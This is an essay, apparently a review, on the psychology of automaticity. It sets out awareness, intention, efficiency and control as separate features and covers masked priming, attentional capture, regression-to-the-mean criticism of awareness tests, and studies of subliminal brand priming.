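# The separable features of automaticity and what they mean for nonconscious goals in people and AI systems

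## What psychologists mean by an automatic process

Psychologists call a mental process automatic when it seems to run by itself. Examples include blinking at a puff of air, reading a familiar word, riding a bicycle and lashing out in anger. The usual opposite is "controlled", which describes working out a long multiplication or following directions through an unfamiliar city. *Automaticity* (Moors, 2016), a review of the research, starts from the everyday use of the word, in which people call something automatic when their mind is elsewhere while they do it, when they cannot prevent or stop it, or when it happens fast. Many researchers now treat these as separate properties that need not occur together, though they once tended to treat them as signs of a single property. The difference matters for a goal that nobody consciously chose, in a person or in an AI system, because calling it "automatic"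 could mean any of several things.

Whether an action counts as "automatic" depends on which features one has in mind. An experienced typist copying a letter is typing intentionally, and she can stop if the phone rings. But she gives little attention to each keystroke and is unaware of the details of her typing. If a colleague asks which finger she uses for "c", she may have to move her hands to find out.

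Driving is also hard to classify as automatic or controlled. A practised driver brakes at a red light almost without thinking, but can also decide to run the light in an emergency. Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin (1982), in *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention*, mention a study of skilled competition drivers in which a little alcohol barely affected driving forwards but significantly worsened driving in reverse. They presume that reversing was unfamiliar enough to need the effortful processing that alcohol impairs. They also doubt that any task is purely automatic or purely controlled. In tennis, for example, an expert deliberately decides to aim for the far right corner, then makes the shot using well-learned movements.

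One response is to classify each aspect of an action separately. In *On Automaticity and Control*, the philosopher Wayne Wu proposes that an aspect is controlled if it is there because the agent intended an action with that aspect, and automatic otherwise. When someone reaches for a particular cup, the choice of cup is controlled, while the grip and joint rotation are automatic. Similarly, the typist's words are controlled, but the finger movements are automatic. This helps, but it still applies only one test, intention, to every aspect. Psychologists have mostly applied several tests to the same process, so they can describe the typist's finger movements as needing very little attention but still being open to interruption.

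### From two kinds of process to a list of features

Wegner and Bargh, in a 1998 handbook chapter on control and automaticity in social life, trace the contrast between automatic and controlled processes back at least to David Hartley, who in 1749 divided the body's motions into automatic and voluntary. The modern version dates from the 1970s. In 1975 Michael Posner and Charles Snyder combined three properties into one kind of process, describing automatic processes as those that can occur without intention, without conscious awareness and without interfering with other mental activity.

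Two years later, a set of experiments established the idea in cognitive psychology. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, the second of a pair of papers, describe a search task. Before each trial, participants memorised one to four characters. They then watched 20 displays in rapid succession, each with up to four characters, and had to spot any memorised one. In the consistent condition, targets and distractors never swapped roles, so that, for example, digits were always targets and consonants always distractors. In the varied condition, a letter that was a target on one trial could be a distractor on the next. Accuracy fell steeply in the varied condition as the number of characters to remember or scan increased, but the extra load had almost no effect in the consistent condition. Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that participants were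 using two different processes, a controlled search that checks items one by one and an automatic detection that handles them in parallel.

They also watched automatic detection develop. Four new participants searched for consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. Over 1,500 trials their hit rate rose from just over 50% to about 90%. At first they all reported rehearsing the targets, but after roughly 600 trials they had largely stopped noticing any such effort. After 2,100 trials the experimenters swapped targets and distractors, and performance dropped well below its first-day level. Even though the participants had been told about the swap, they needed about 2,100 further trials to get back to a level that had originally taken them about 900.

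Shiffrin and Schneider's classic two-process theory defines an automatic process as a sequence of elements in long-term memory that nearly always becomes active in response to a particular input, without needing the person's active control or attention. Automatic processes also take a lot of training, resist change once learned, usually run too quickly for the person to notice their parts, and continue to completion once started. Some begin under the person's control, so even this theory did not strictly require the absence of intention.

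By 1982, Schneider and colleagues, who had drawn up the list, conceded that none of the characteristics researchers had proposed for telling automatic and controlled processes apart was both necessary and sufficient. They used two rules instead. A process is automatic if it uses no general mental resources, or if it uses them in response to a stimulus however hard the person tries to ignore that stimulus. The first rule concerns how much attention a process needs, while the second concerns a different property, whether a person can resist the process.

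The social psychologist John Bargh separated these features explicitly in papers of 1989 and 1994. The later paper, *The four horsemen of automaticity*, named them as awareness, intention, efficiency and control, and held that most processes that interest social psychologists have some mixture of the four. Wegner and Bargh then used the same four features as a working definition to re-examine the famous experiments of their field. In Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Milgram described the procedure to 100 other people, and all of them predicted that they would stop before 300 volts. Very few actual participants did. Wegner and Bargh count this obedience as behaviour that ran against people's likely intentions. For Solomon Asch's conformity studies, they emphasise instead that participants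 did not realise how far the majority had swayed them. They point out that no classic experiment produced behaviour that was automatic in all four respects; each temporarily removed one kind of control or another.

The history also explains why "automatic" is less clearly defined than "conscious." In *The Unbearable Automaticity of Being* (1999), Bargh and Chartrand observed that psychologists had agreed for a century that a conscious process is one the person is aware of, intends, puts effort into and can stop. They had no such agreement about automatic processes. Research on skills had studied acts that people start deliberately and then carry out with little effort, while research on early perception had studied processes that start without intention and often without awareness. The two had little in common except that each lacked at least one of the four conscious features, and "automatic"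 had come to mean any process that lacked one or more of them, in any combination.

In 2006, Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer added more features to the list, such as speed and dependence on the stimulus alone. They asked whether each feature could be defined without mentioning the others.

### The four features and the idea of a goal

A person is unaware when not conscious of a stimulus, of its influence, or of the process or goal at work. A process is unintentional when it was not caused by a goal to engage in it. It is efficient when it needs little or no attention, so it can continue during a demanding second task. It is uncontrollable when a person who wants to prevent, change or stop it cannot. Many authors add a fifth feature, speed, meaning that the process takes little time. Moors warns against confusing this with the duration of the stimulus, since a word shown briefly can start a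 slow process.

Awareness needs the most care, because the word covers several claims. Moors counts a process as unconscious if its input, its output or the transition between them is outside the person's awareness. This standard is easy to meet. The typist sees the letter she is copying and the words on her screen, but her typing is still unconscious if she is unaware of what happens in between. The same standard covers the very different case of someone who never saw the stimulus at all.

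Intention and control both depend on goals. In this literature, a goal is a representation of a desired state that can guide behaviour towards that state, whether or not the representation is conscious. Wegner and Bargh credit Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) with the discovery that psychologists could study human control on the model of self-guiding machines. A thermostat, for example, has a goal, such as 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and regulates a system to meet it. If goals need not be conscious, "unintentional" can mean either that no conscious goal started the process or that no goal of any kind did, and claims about nonconscious goal pursuit depend on which is meant.

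According to Moors, a person controls a process when they have a goal about it, the desired state comes about, and the goal causes it to come about. If a man wants his hiccups to stop and they stop by coincidence, he has not controlled them. Control amounts to intention when the goal is to engage in the process, and to what people ordinarily call being able to stop when the goal is to prevent or interrupt it. Moors uses the term "uncontrolled", which applies even when nobody has tried to intervene. "Uncontrollable" is a stronger term that applies only if the process withstands an actual attempt to intervene.

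Most of these features also come in degrees. A process may need a little attention or a lot, it may take more or less time, and people may have partial control over it. Researchers still disagree about whether consciousness comes in degrees in the same way.

### Four laboratory tasks

Much of the evidence about these features comes from a handful of tasks.

In a priming experiment, the researcher presents one stimulus, the prime, and measures its effect on how people handle a later stimulus or task. For instance, people typically recognise the word "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "bread". The later task can also be quite different from the prime. Bargh and Chartrand describe an experiment in which people who had encountered hostile words in a language exercise later gave another person longer electric shocks.

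In masked priming, a prime appears for a few hundredths of a second before another image covers it, and people usually do not report seeing it. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) used this method with a number-comparison task, in which a hidden number can speed up the response to a visible one if both call for the same answer. Such an effect suggests that people processed a stimulus they were unaware of, provided the researcher has checked that they did not see it.

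The Stroop task, which dates from 1935, asks people to name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed. If the word "RED" appears in green ink, the correct answer is "green", and people give it more slowly than they would for a neutral word. The delay indicates that they read the word even though the task didn't require it. Schneider and colleagues add that poor readers show less of this interference, and that people usually give the right answer, though it takes effort.

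The dual-task method measures attention by making two activities compete for it. Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. If a person has 100 units of capacity and each of two tasks needs 75, performance should suffer when the person does both at once. If it doesn't, at least one task must need much less. They cite a study in which people typed while repeating aloud prose they were hearing, with little or no loss in performance.

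Each method most directly tests one or two features of automaticity. Masking a prime limits awareness of the stimulus, and a second task uses up attention. In the Stroop task, reading conflicts with the person's current goal, so the task tests both intention and control. Psychologists have disagreed about whether a result about one feature supports any conclusion about the others.

### One package or several properties

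According to the package view, the features always or nearly always occur together, so an unconscious process will also be unintentional, efficient and uncontrollable. Naccache and colleagues wrote that theories of their day treated unconscious processes as automatic and requiring no attention, an assumption their experiment tested. W. W. Norton's textbook passage *Automatic Versus Controlled Processing* likewise contrasts slow, one-step-at-a-time "conscious" processes with fast "automatic" ones, as if "automatic" simply meant "unconscious".

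Moors traces some of the reasons for holding the package view to the concepts themselves. Some theorists regard consciousness as an ingredient of true control, and others equate it with attention. Other reasons are causal. Perhaps goals direct attention, attention makes things conscious, and consciousness permits control. If each step were both necessary and sufficient for the next, knowing one feature would be enough to know the others.

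On the decompositional view, researchers must define and test each feature separately, because a process can have some features without the others. Its defenders answer the conceptual argument by saying that the features' definitions need not overlap. For example, the definition "needs little attention" does not refer to consciousness or goals. They accept that some causal links may exist, but question whether the links run both ways. Attention might be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, for instance.

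The claim that attention is always necessary for consciousness is harder to prove than to refute. Proving it would require examining every case, and Moors notes that in practice researchers examine a few and generalise. One sound case of consciousness without attention would refute it. A single exception would not refute the looser package view that the features nearly always coincide. To challenge that view, critics need to show that exceptions are common or that they occur in the processes people care about.

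The choice between these views affects what a researcher can conclude from an experiment. Suppose participants never noticed a prime, but it changed what they did. On the package view, the researcher can also call the effect unintentional, efficient and uncontrollable. On the decompositional view, the result is evidence only about awareness of the prime. The researcher would need to add a demanding second task to test efficiency, and tell participants to resist the effect to test control.

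## What a person can be unaware of

Someone who "never noticed" a prime may not have seen it at all, or may have seen it clearly without knowing that it affected her. In 1992 Bargh distinguished awareness of a stimulus from awareness of its influence. A person can also be unaware of the process or goal that connects what she saw with what she did.

A well-known example of people being unaware of an influence on them comes from a shopping experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in the 1970s. They asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings, all in plain view. People tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but they explained the choice by the quality of the stockings. When the researchers asked whether position had mattered, people denied it.

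Moors's division of a process into input, output and the transition between them helps to sort such cases. The shoppers were aware of the input (the stockings) and the output (a preference), but apparently not of what led from one to the other. People shown a masked prime are unaware of the input itself. People can also be unaware of the output. In their 2014 critical review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks imagine a lawyer who rejects a potential juror because of a judgement about the juror that he doesn't know he has made. They also divide the transition more finely. A doctor may notice a symptom without knowing that it predicts an illness, or may use a feature of a mammogram without knowing how it enters the diagnosis.

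Newell and Shanks point out that people who don't notice a cue also don't notice how they use it. But people can notice a cue and still be unaware of how they use it, as the stockings study shows.

Unawareness of a goal is harder to establish than the other two kinds of unawareness. Moors cites experiments in which a hidden cue pointed to one of two tasks, such as judging a word's sound or its meaning. People responded faster when the hidden cue matched the task they had been told to do, and she takes this as evidence that unconscious goals can act on visible words. But they presumably knew about both tasks from their instructions. They were unaware of the cue, which is not quite the same as being unaware of a goal. The same doubt applies to experiments with hidden stop signals.

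### Testing whether people saw the stimulus

The strictest common test of awareness requires people to guess when they are unsure. In *Specifying attentional top-down influences on subsequent unconscious semantic processing* (Martens and Kiefer, 2009), participants first did a priming experiment without knowing that it contained hidden words. The researchers then told them about the words and gave them a new task. On each trial, they had to say whether a masked item was a word or a row of one repeated letter, guessing if necessary.

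Answering "word" to a word is a hit, and answering "word" to a row of letters is a false alarm. The usual measure of how well someone can tell the two apart is

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose a participant has a hit rate of .60 and a false-alarm rate of .40. The two z values are about 0.253 and −0.253, so d′ is about 0.51. A participant who says "word" 60% of the time whatever appears has a d′ of zero.

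The subtraction matters because people differ in how readily they say yes. A cautious participant with a hit rate of .30 and a false-alarm rate of .15 also has a d′ of about 0.51. She can tell words from letter rows as well as the first participant, but she will seem unable to see most of the words if the experimenter only counts how often she claims to see one.

A score near zero still doesn't prove that people saw nothing, because a short or noisy test can easily miss weak awareness. The psychologist David Shanks and two colleagues analysed 67 experiments on contextual cuing, a form of learning that researchers had taken to be unconscious. None of the experiments had found significant awareness, but when the three pooled the results, they found a small but reliable amount (a standardised effect of 0.16). The average test had a statistical power of about 0.2, or a one-in-five chance of detecting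 a real effect.

Forced guessing can also overestimate awareness. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the primary visual cortex, say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they can often guess correctly where an object in that area is or how it is moving. A guessing test alone would count them as aware. Newell and Shanks doubt that blindsight is truly unconscious vision. They cite work by Morten Overgaard and colleagues, who let people choose among answers such as "brief glimpse" and "almost clear experience" instead of yes or no. With the finer scale, people's reports matched their accuracy more closely.

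### Asking people what they noticed

Subjective reports, in which people say what they saw, measure experience more directly than guesses do, but they depend on people's caution and memory. In *Problems with Bargh's definition of unconscious* (2014), a post on the blog Mind Hacks, Tom Stafford objects that many studies follow Bargh in treating "unconscious" as "not reported at the time". A person may have been fully conscious of an influence without mentioning it. Stafford also complains that researchers attribute differences between group averages to the reasoning of individuals. A prime can change the average without changing the behaviour of every participant who denies being influenced.

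In funnelled debriefing, the researcher tries to draw out more of what participants noticed by asking general questions about the experiment's purpose, then narrower ones about the prime and its possible influence. Bargh and colleagues had found in an earlier experiment that people walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words related to old age. In a 1996 experiment, they used funnelled debriefing with 19 participants who had unscrambled such sentences. Only one showed any awareness of a link between the words and the elderly.

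Newell and Shanks think this kind of evidence is weak. They want an awareness test to meet four standards:

- **Reliability:** the answers shouldn't depend on things that don't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter.
- **Relevance:** the questions should concern only information that matters to the behaviour.
- **Immediacy:** the test should come during the behaviour or as soon as possible after it.
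- **Sensitivity:** people should get the same cues to help them remember as they had when they acted.

By these standards, they say, only the last question in the 1996 debriefing was relevant, which asked whether participants had noticed a connection with age, and the other questions added noise. They also cite a 2012 study by Stéphane Doyen and colleagues, who used the same walking task but had people choose among four pictures of possible themes, including an elderly person. Primed participants showed significantly more awareness of the theme than unprimed ones. This counts against the claim that people noticed nothing about the primes, though choosing the right picture doesn't show that they knew the words had affected their walking.

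Newell and Shanks also use the relevance standard to criticize the stockings experiment. Shoppers may have inspected the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would lead them to the rightmost pair. "Quality" would then be an honest account of their decision, and position would have mattered only because it set the order of inspection. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a conjecture because nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs this way.

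From cases like these, Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decision making in the areas they reviewed. Several replies accept much of their advice about method but find the conclusion too broad. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that research hasn't established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but worry that readers will infer that no unconscious influences exist. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, also reject general scepticism about unconscious processes. Sher and Winkielman (2014) argue that the real issue is whether the mind can use information without being able to report that use, and they think the mind's architecture makes this likely. Their argument gives a reason to expect unconscious influences, but showing one in a particular experiment still requires a good test.

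### Selecting the "unaware" participants

Researchers often use an awareness test to exclude participants who seem aware, then analyse the rest. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, argues that this step can create apparent evidence of unconscious processing where there is none.

The trouble is measurement error. A low score on an awareness test may reflect low awareness or bad luck, and a group chosen for its low scores will have had more than its share of bad luck. Shanks illustrated this with 200 simulated participants. Each has a single store of knowledge, S, which averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and zero means no knowledge. The same S determines both scores:

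performance = 100 × S + 30 × error

awareness = 0.30 × S + a separate error

The errors in the performance and awareness scores both average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Performance could be, for example, a priming effect in milliseconds, and awareness a d′. In this model, a group with no awareness shows no priming on average, so none of the priming is unconscious. But when Shanks kept only the participants with awareness scores of zero or less, their average priming effect was still 64 milliseconds, against 101 for the whole sample. Most of these "unaware" participants had some awareness that the noisy test failed to detect.

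This is regression to the mean. If r is the correlation between the two measures, a group selected by awareness score is expected to perform r times as far from the mean as it scored on awareness, with both distances in standard deviations. In the simulation, r was 0.28. The quarter of participants with the lowest awareness scores averaged about 1.3 standard deviations below the mean, so their expected performance is only about 0.36 below it. If the awareness test were no better than a coin toss, r would be zero, and the half of the sample labeled "unaware" would show the full priming effect.

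Shanks applies this to a well-known study of eye-blink conditioning by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, in which people learned to blink at a sound that came before a puff of air. Participants who scored poorly on a questionnaire about the order of events still learned when the sound overlapped with the puff, but not when a gap separated them. Regression to the mean predicts this pattern, because awareness and learning were strongly correlated (about 0.7) when there was a gap and almost uncorrelated when there was an overlap. Shanks admits that it doesn't explain why the correlations differed. His argument also doesn't show that the participants were aware. When he ran another simulation that included people who truly were unaware, selecting low scorers gave the same kind of result, so this method can't show whether low scorers were aware.

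Shanks's criticism is still disputed. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, used their own simulations to argue that he overestimates the artefact. A rejoinder, *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, defends his criticism. Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding pitfalls*, propose keeping the selection but testing awareness with Bayes factors, which compare how well a person's answers fit "no knowledge" and "some knowledge", so that an inconclusive score no longer counts as unawareness. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer prefer to drop the selection. They calculate that even trials people report as poorly visible can come from conditions in which people discriminate the stimulus quite well, and they recommend looking for experimental changes that affect priming and visibility differently.

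*How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming* (2024), an experiment that varied how long the hidden words stayed on screen, found that the method of analysis was critical to whether priming counted as unconscious. The more persuasive studies therefore show that the group as a whole can't identify the prime, rather than picking out a few people who scored low at identifying it. They then change something else to see how it affects the priming.

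### Hidden primes that depend on attention

Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) used the number-comparison task in *Unconscious Masked Priming Depends on Temporal Attention*. Participants pressed one button for visible numbers above 5 and another for those below it. A hidden number appeared for 29 milliseconds shortly before each visible one, and the two matched if they were on the same side of 5. In most such experiments, the visible number always appears at the same moment, so people can prepare for it. The researchers wondered whether that preparation also helps them process the hidden number.

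In the first experiment, the visible number appeared at a predictable moment in some sessions and at an unpredictable one in others, which mixed in trials with different timing. The researchers compared only trials with identical timing. A matching hidden number sped up responses by 19 milliseconds when people could predict when the visible number would appear, and had no reliable effect when they couldn't. In the second experiment, a green square sometimes signaled that the visible number was coming. This priming effect was 13.5 milliseconds with the signal and 0.7 without it. In the third, the word "early" or "late" indicated when to expect the visible number and was right 80% of the time. For numbers that came early, priming was 14.4 milliseconds when people expected them early and 2.5 when they expected them late.

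None of the 36 participants reported seeing a hidden number. When the researchers asked them to compare the hidden numbers with 5, the average d′ in the three experiments was −0.04, −0.07 and −0.09, slightly below the zero expected from guessing. Each experiment had only 12 participants, so a little awareness could have escaped detection. People also responded more slowly without attention, which might have given the hidden number's effect time to fade. But priming was still 16.4 milliseconds among the slower attended responses and only 3.8 among the faster unattended ones.

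Kiefer (2008) pointed out in *Top-down modulation of unconscious 'automatic' processes* that the cues directed attention to the visible number, which followed the hidden one by a tenth of a second. Attention might therefore have changed how people handled the visible number, not the hidden one. It was also unclear whether the result would hold for the meaning of words, because the hidden numbers may only have prepared a button press.

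Kiefer and Brendel (2006) asked participants to decide whether a visible string of letters was a real word, after showing them a hidden word that was sometimes related in meaning. They recorded the N400, an electrical brain response that is larger when a word doesn't fit what came before. A cue to pay attention came either shortly before the hidden word or so much earlier that participants' attention had probably lapsed by the time the word appeared. The hidden word's effect on the N400 started earliest and was strongest when the hidden word appeared while participants were attending and the visible word followed quickly. In a second experiment, participants concentrated on the visible word and had no use for the cue, and the effect was no longer significant.

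Kiefer and Brendel call attention a "prerequisite" for the effect, which seems a little strong, because inattention in the first experiment weakened and delayed the effect but didn't eliminate it. A non-significant brain response also doesn't prove that the hidden word had no effect, for the same reason that a non-significant awareness score doesn't prove that people saw nothing.

### The amount of attention and the current task

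Martens and Kiefer varied how much attention people had left for a hidden word. Before each hidden word appeared, participants did either an easy task, checking whether a visible word contained a capital letter, or a hard one, checking whether its first or last letter had a closed shape, as "A" and "B" do. They then decided whether a second visible item was a real word. A hidden word related in meaning to that item sped up the decision by 40.2 milliseconds after the easy task but by only 13.5 after the hard one, which was not significant. When more than a second passed between the hard task and the hidden word, the speedup largely recovered, to 35 milliseconds.

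The awareness measure, d′, averaged 0.14 after the hard task, which is small but significantly above zero, so participants may have glimpsed some of the hidden words. After the easy task it averaged −0.08. If glimpses had caused the priming, priming should have been larger after the hard task, but it was smaller.

The hard task might also have reduced priming because it directed people to the shapes of letters rather than to whole words. In a second experiment, Martens and Kiefer compared the letter-shape task with a task about meaning, in which people judged whether a word named something living. When the hidden word came half a second after the answer, priming was 43.7 milliseconds following the meaning task and absent following the letter task. At a fifth of a second, the pattern in response times reversed, with 38.4 milliseconds of priming after the letter task and an unreliable 12.2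 after the meaning task. Martens and Kiefer attribute this to the small number of trials and cite a later study, with twice as many trials for each time gap, that found the expected pattern. They had also removed six of the original 41 participants for recognising the hidden words, the kind of selection that Shanks criticises. On its own, this experiment is weak evidence that the current task matters.

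The effect of something people are unaware of seeing can depend on the task they are doing. *Attentional sensitization of unconscious visual processing* (Kiefer, Adams and Zovko, 2012) reviews studies in which hidden shapes sped up responses when people were judging shape, but the same shapes had no such effect when people were told to judge colour instead. In another study, whether a hidden word was pleasant or unpleasant mattered when people were sorting visible words by pleasantness, but not when they were sorting them into living and non-living things.

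Kiefer explains such results with a gating mechanism. Regions at the front of the brain represent the current task. They make neurons that process relevant information more responsive and neurons that process irrelevant information less so. A hidden word can then affect behaviour only along pathways that the task has already opened. The person needn't be aware of the word, because this preparation happens before the word appears.

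It is still uncertain how far nonconscious processing depends on attention and goals. *The Role of Spatial Attention in Nonconscious Processing* reports that unseen faces had effects whether or not people attended to their location, and concludes that the need for attention varies with the type of information. Prasad and Mishra (2019), in *The Nature of Unconscious Attention to Subliminal Cues*, find that people's goals fairly consistently influence the effects of primes in masked-priming studies. Studies in which an unseen flash draws attention to a location are more divided, but most conclude that it does so regardless of what people are looking for.

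The masked-priming results show that being unaware of a stimulus does not guarantee the other features of automaticity. Processing a number or word that people fail to see can still require their attention and depend on what they are trying to do. Attention can also strengthen the effect of a hidden stimulus without making people aware of it. The priming was still unintentional, because the participants had goals only for the visible items.

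## Processes that start without intention

Masked priming is a fairly clear case of unintentional processing. Other cases are harder to classify because intention has several parts. Under Moors's three conditions for control, a person starts a process intentionally only if they have a goal to engage in it, the process occurs, and the goal causes it to occur.

A process is usually unintentional because the person had no goal to start it. A passenger who catches her own name in a stranger's conversation, for example, had no goal to listen. In other cases the person has the goal, but it doesn't cause the process. An actor may want to cry in the last scene and then cry because he has dust in his eye, so his tears are unintentional. The process can also fail to occur, as when someone tries to fall asleep and stays awake, but then the attempt has failed and there is no process to call unintentional.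 Whether the attempt succeeds matters more when the goal is to stop a process, because the unwanted process may continue anyway.

### Conscious goals and goals of any kind

"Unintentional" has a weaker meaning, that the process was not started by a conscious goal to engage in it, and a stronger one, that it was not started by any such goal, conscious or nonconscious.

An experiment by Ric and Muller, which Moors describes, shows how the two senses can differ. Participants got a masked instruction either to add numbers or just to represent them, then two masked numbers, then a visible number or letter to classify. They classified a visible number faster if it was the sum of the masked ones, but only when the instruction was to add. If that instruction gave them an unconscious goal to add, their adding was unintentional only in the weaker sense. But the instruction may have made sums come to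 mind by association instead, without creating a goal, much as "doctor" makes people quicker to recognise "nurse".

A process can depend on a goal to do something else. In a study by Van Opstal and colleagues, also covered in Moors's review, people judged whether two visible items were the same, and they also made this comparison on a hidden pair shown just before. They had no goal to compare the hidden items, so that comparison was unintentional in both senses, but it seems to have been a by-product of their conscious goal to compare the visible ones.

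Bargh divided automatic processes into three classes according to what they need in order to start:

- **Preconscious** processes need only the stimulus. His examples include liking or disliking something on sight, and thinking of a stereotype on meeting a member of a group.
- **Postconscious** processes need some recent conscious thought that is still having an effect. Someone who has just read the word "stubborn" in a magazine is more likely to judge a new colleague stubborn.
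- **Goal-dependent** processes need an intention to begin with and then run by themselves, like a practised typist's keystrokes once she has decided to copy a letter.

Only preconscious processes fit the everyday picture of a stimulus setting off a response by itself. It is hard to show that a process is preconscious, because participants in an experiment nearly always have a task, which gives them a goal.

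### Attention that jumps to a flash

Folk, Remington and Johnston (1992), in *Involuntary covert orienting is contingent on attentional control settings*, concluded that a cue captures people's attention involuntarily only when it matches what the task requires them to look for. Psychologists call this contingent capture. The researchers showed a cue before each target. In their first experiment, the cue was an object that appeared abruptly. When it appeared away from the target's location, it slowed people who were looking for a target that also appeared abruptly, but not people who were looking for a target that stood out by its colour. In the second experiment, the cue stood out by colour, and it slowed the search for colour targets more than the search for abrupt ones.

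Many later experiments use colours alone. People searching for a green target respond faster when a green cue has just appeared at the target's location than when it has appeared elsewhere, while the location of a blue cue makes no such difference (*Novel evidence for cue-based retrieval of top-down sets in spatial cueing*). In *Top-down knowledge surpasses selection history in influencing attentional guidance*, the difference was 38 to 68 milliseconds for cues in the target's colour. For other colours it ranged from −35 to 8 milliseconds and was never reliably different from zero. *Priming of pop-out in the spatial-cueing paradigm* also found a large effect of matching cues. It describes contingent capture as well replicated, although letting the target and non-target colours swap between trials can mask it.

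Critics have offered the simpler explanation that, when the target is red on every trial, red things may attract attention because people have just been responding to red, whatever their current goal. Moors thinks this could explain a 1998 experiment by Folk and Remington equally well. In the experiment that produced the 38-to-68-millisecond effects, the researchers addressed this objection by telling participants halfway through that colour no longer mattered. According to the paper's title, knowledge outweighs history. Moors nevertheless considers it clear that past selections and rewards can direct attention independently of current goals.

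The best-known evidence against contingent capture comes from Jan Theeuwes. In his task, people look for the one item with a different shape, such as a diamond among circles. Sometimes another item has a different colour, which is irrelevant to the task but slows people's responses. *The Attentional Capture Debate* also argues that people often select salient objects even when they are trying to ignore them.

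Defenders reply that someone looking for an odd shape may be looking for anything odd, so the odd colour matches her goal. *Signal suppression makes search less effortful* states this reply, and a comparison in *35+ years of the additional singleton task* fits it. The odd colour interfered much more when the target's shape and the distractor's colour changed unpredictably than when people always searched for a green diamond and could look for that in particular. Practice at ignoring the same distractor might also have helped them.

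Sudden events are harder to fit into the theory. Lien and Ruthruff (2023), in *Shattering the Attentional Window*, agree that whether an odd colour captures attention depends largely on what people are searching for, but they also describe evidence that abrupt onsets capture it during a difficult search. *Novel tests of capture by irrelevant abrupt onsets* notes that Folk and Remington themselves later found capture by abrupt onsets that people were not looking for. The onsets seem to have to be rare, because people quickly get used to frequent ones. It is therefore well established that capture by colour depends on people's goals, but a rare flash may capture attention even when it doesn't match what they are searching for.

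*Top-Down Prioritization of Salient Items May Produce the So-Called Stimulus-Driven Capture* proposes that even attending to the flash serves a goal, a permanent one to notice whatever stands out. People would then have a goal when they attend to it, but not a conscious one. This is possible, but a theorist could invent a permanent goal for almost any reaction, including blinking. If we accepted such goals without independent evidence, almost nothing would count as unintentional in the stronger sense of happening without any goal.

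### Habits that need a task

*Stimulus-Response Conflict Tasks and Their Use in Clinical Psychology* (Kleinsorge, 2021) describes a task in which people press the right key for a left-pointing arrow and the left key for a right-pointing arrow. Each arrow briefly activates the wrong response, which people have to overcome. But people who see a right-pointing arrow outside the laboratory feel no urge to press a key on their right.

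Hommel (2019), in *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, reports an experiment in which participants pressed one key for a red circle and another for a green one. The circle could appear on the left or the right. Electrical recordings showed that a circle on the left activated the left hand, even when the correct response was with the right. This happened when participants already knew which colour went with which key, but not when they were given the rule after the circle.

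Hommel concludes that the response is "conditionally automatic", Bargh's term, because a stimulus can trigger the response only after people have prepared for the task. His evidence for this is one experiment, and the recordings might have missed a weak activation. Still, if the circle's position were enough by itself, it should have activated the hand in both conditions.

Researchers were already studying this idea early in the twentieth century, when Narziss Ach had people practise answering nonsense syllables with a rhyme, such as "tup" for "zup". He then asked them to reverse the letters, so that "zup" became "puz". They were slower and made more mistakes with the practised syllables than with new ones, as if each practised syllable still called up its rhyme. But Kurt Lewin found that even 300 repetitions sometimes did not interfere with a new instruction, while in other cases a single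 repetition did.

Lewin thought a habit intrudes when the action is just one step in a larger plan. Someone who has pushed thousands of door handles down will have no trouble with one that goes up if her whole purpose is to open the door. If she is opening it on her way to fetch a glass of water, she may well push the handle down.

The Stroop effect may also depend on the task. Hommel notes that the delay often exceeds 100 milliseconds when people say the ink colour aloud, but shrinks greatly or disappears when they report it by pressing a key. Speaking requires them to produce colour words, which may account for much of the printed word's interference.

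### Hidden advertisements for thirsty people

In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised a cinema's sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola by flashing hidden slogans during a film. The claim was a hoax. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) later reported in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* that a hidden brand name could influence people's choice of drink if they were already thirsty.

In the first experiment, the words "Lipton Ice" flashed 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each, while participants did a visual detection task. A control group was shown the meaningless "Npeic Tol". Everyone then made a hypothetical choice between Lipton Ice and a mineral water, and rated their thirst. Thirstier people were more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they had been shown its name. In the second experiment, the researchers made half the participants thirsty with a salty sweet, and again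 the hidden name affected only thirsty people's choices. Strahan, Spencer and Zanna, in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, had already found that hidden words about thirst influenced people only when they were thirsty.

If the result is sound, the hidden name's influence was unintentional, since nobody meant to follow a word they hadn't noticed. But it worked only through the person's existing goal of drinking something.

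Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009), in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*, doubted that the 2006 study by Karremans and colleagues had checked awareness well enough, because some people can detect words shown for less than 23 milliseconds and the study had tested awareness by asking a separate group to report the word. They studied a different need, the need to concentrate, and tested whether every participant could recognise the hidden logo. Sixty-four people played a computer game in which one of two invented logos flashed for 10 milliseconds. Between rounds they could eat dextrose pills, which many people take to help them concentrate, from bowls marked with each logo. Only tired participants ate more of the brand whose logo had flashed.

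Later tests have given mixed results:

- Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, found that hidden brand names affected thirsty people in two studies. In a third, they added a 15-minute wait before the choice, and the effect disappeared.
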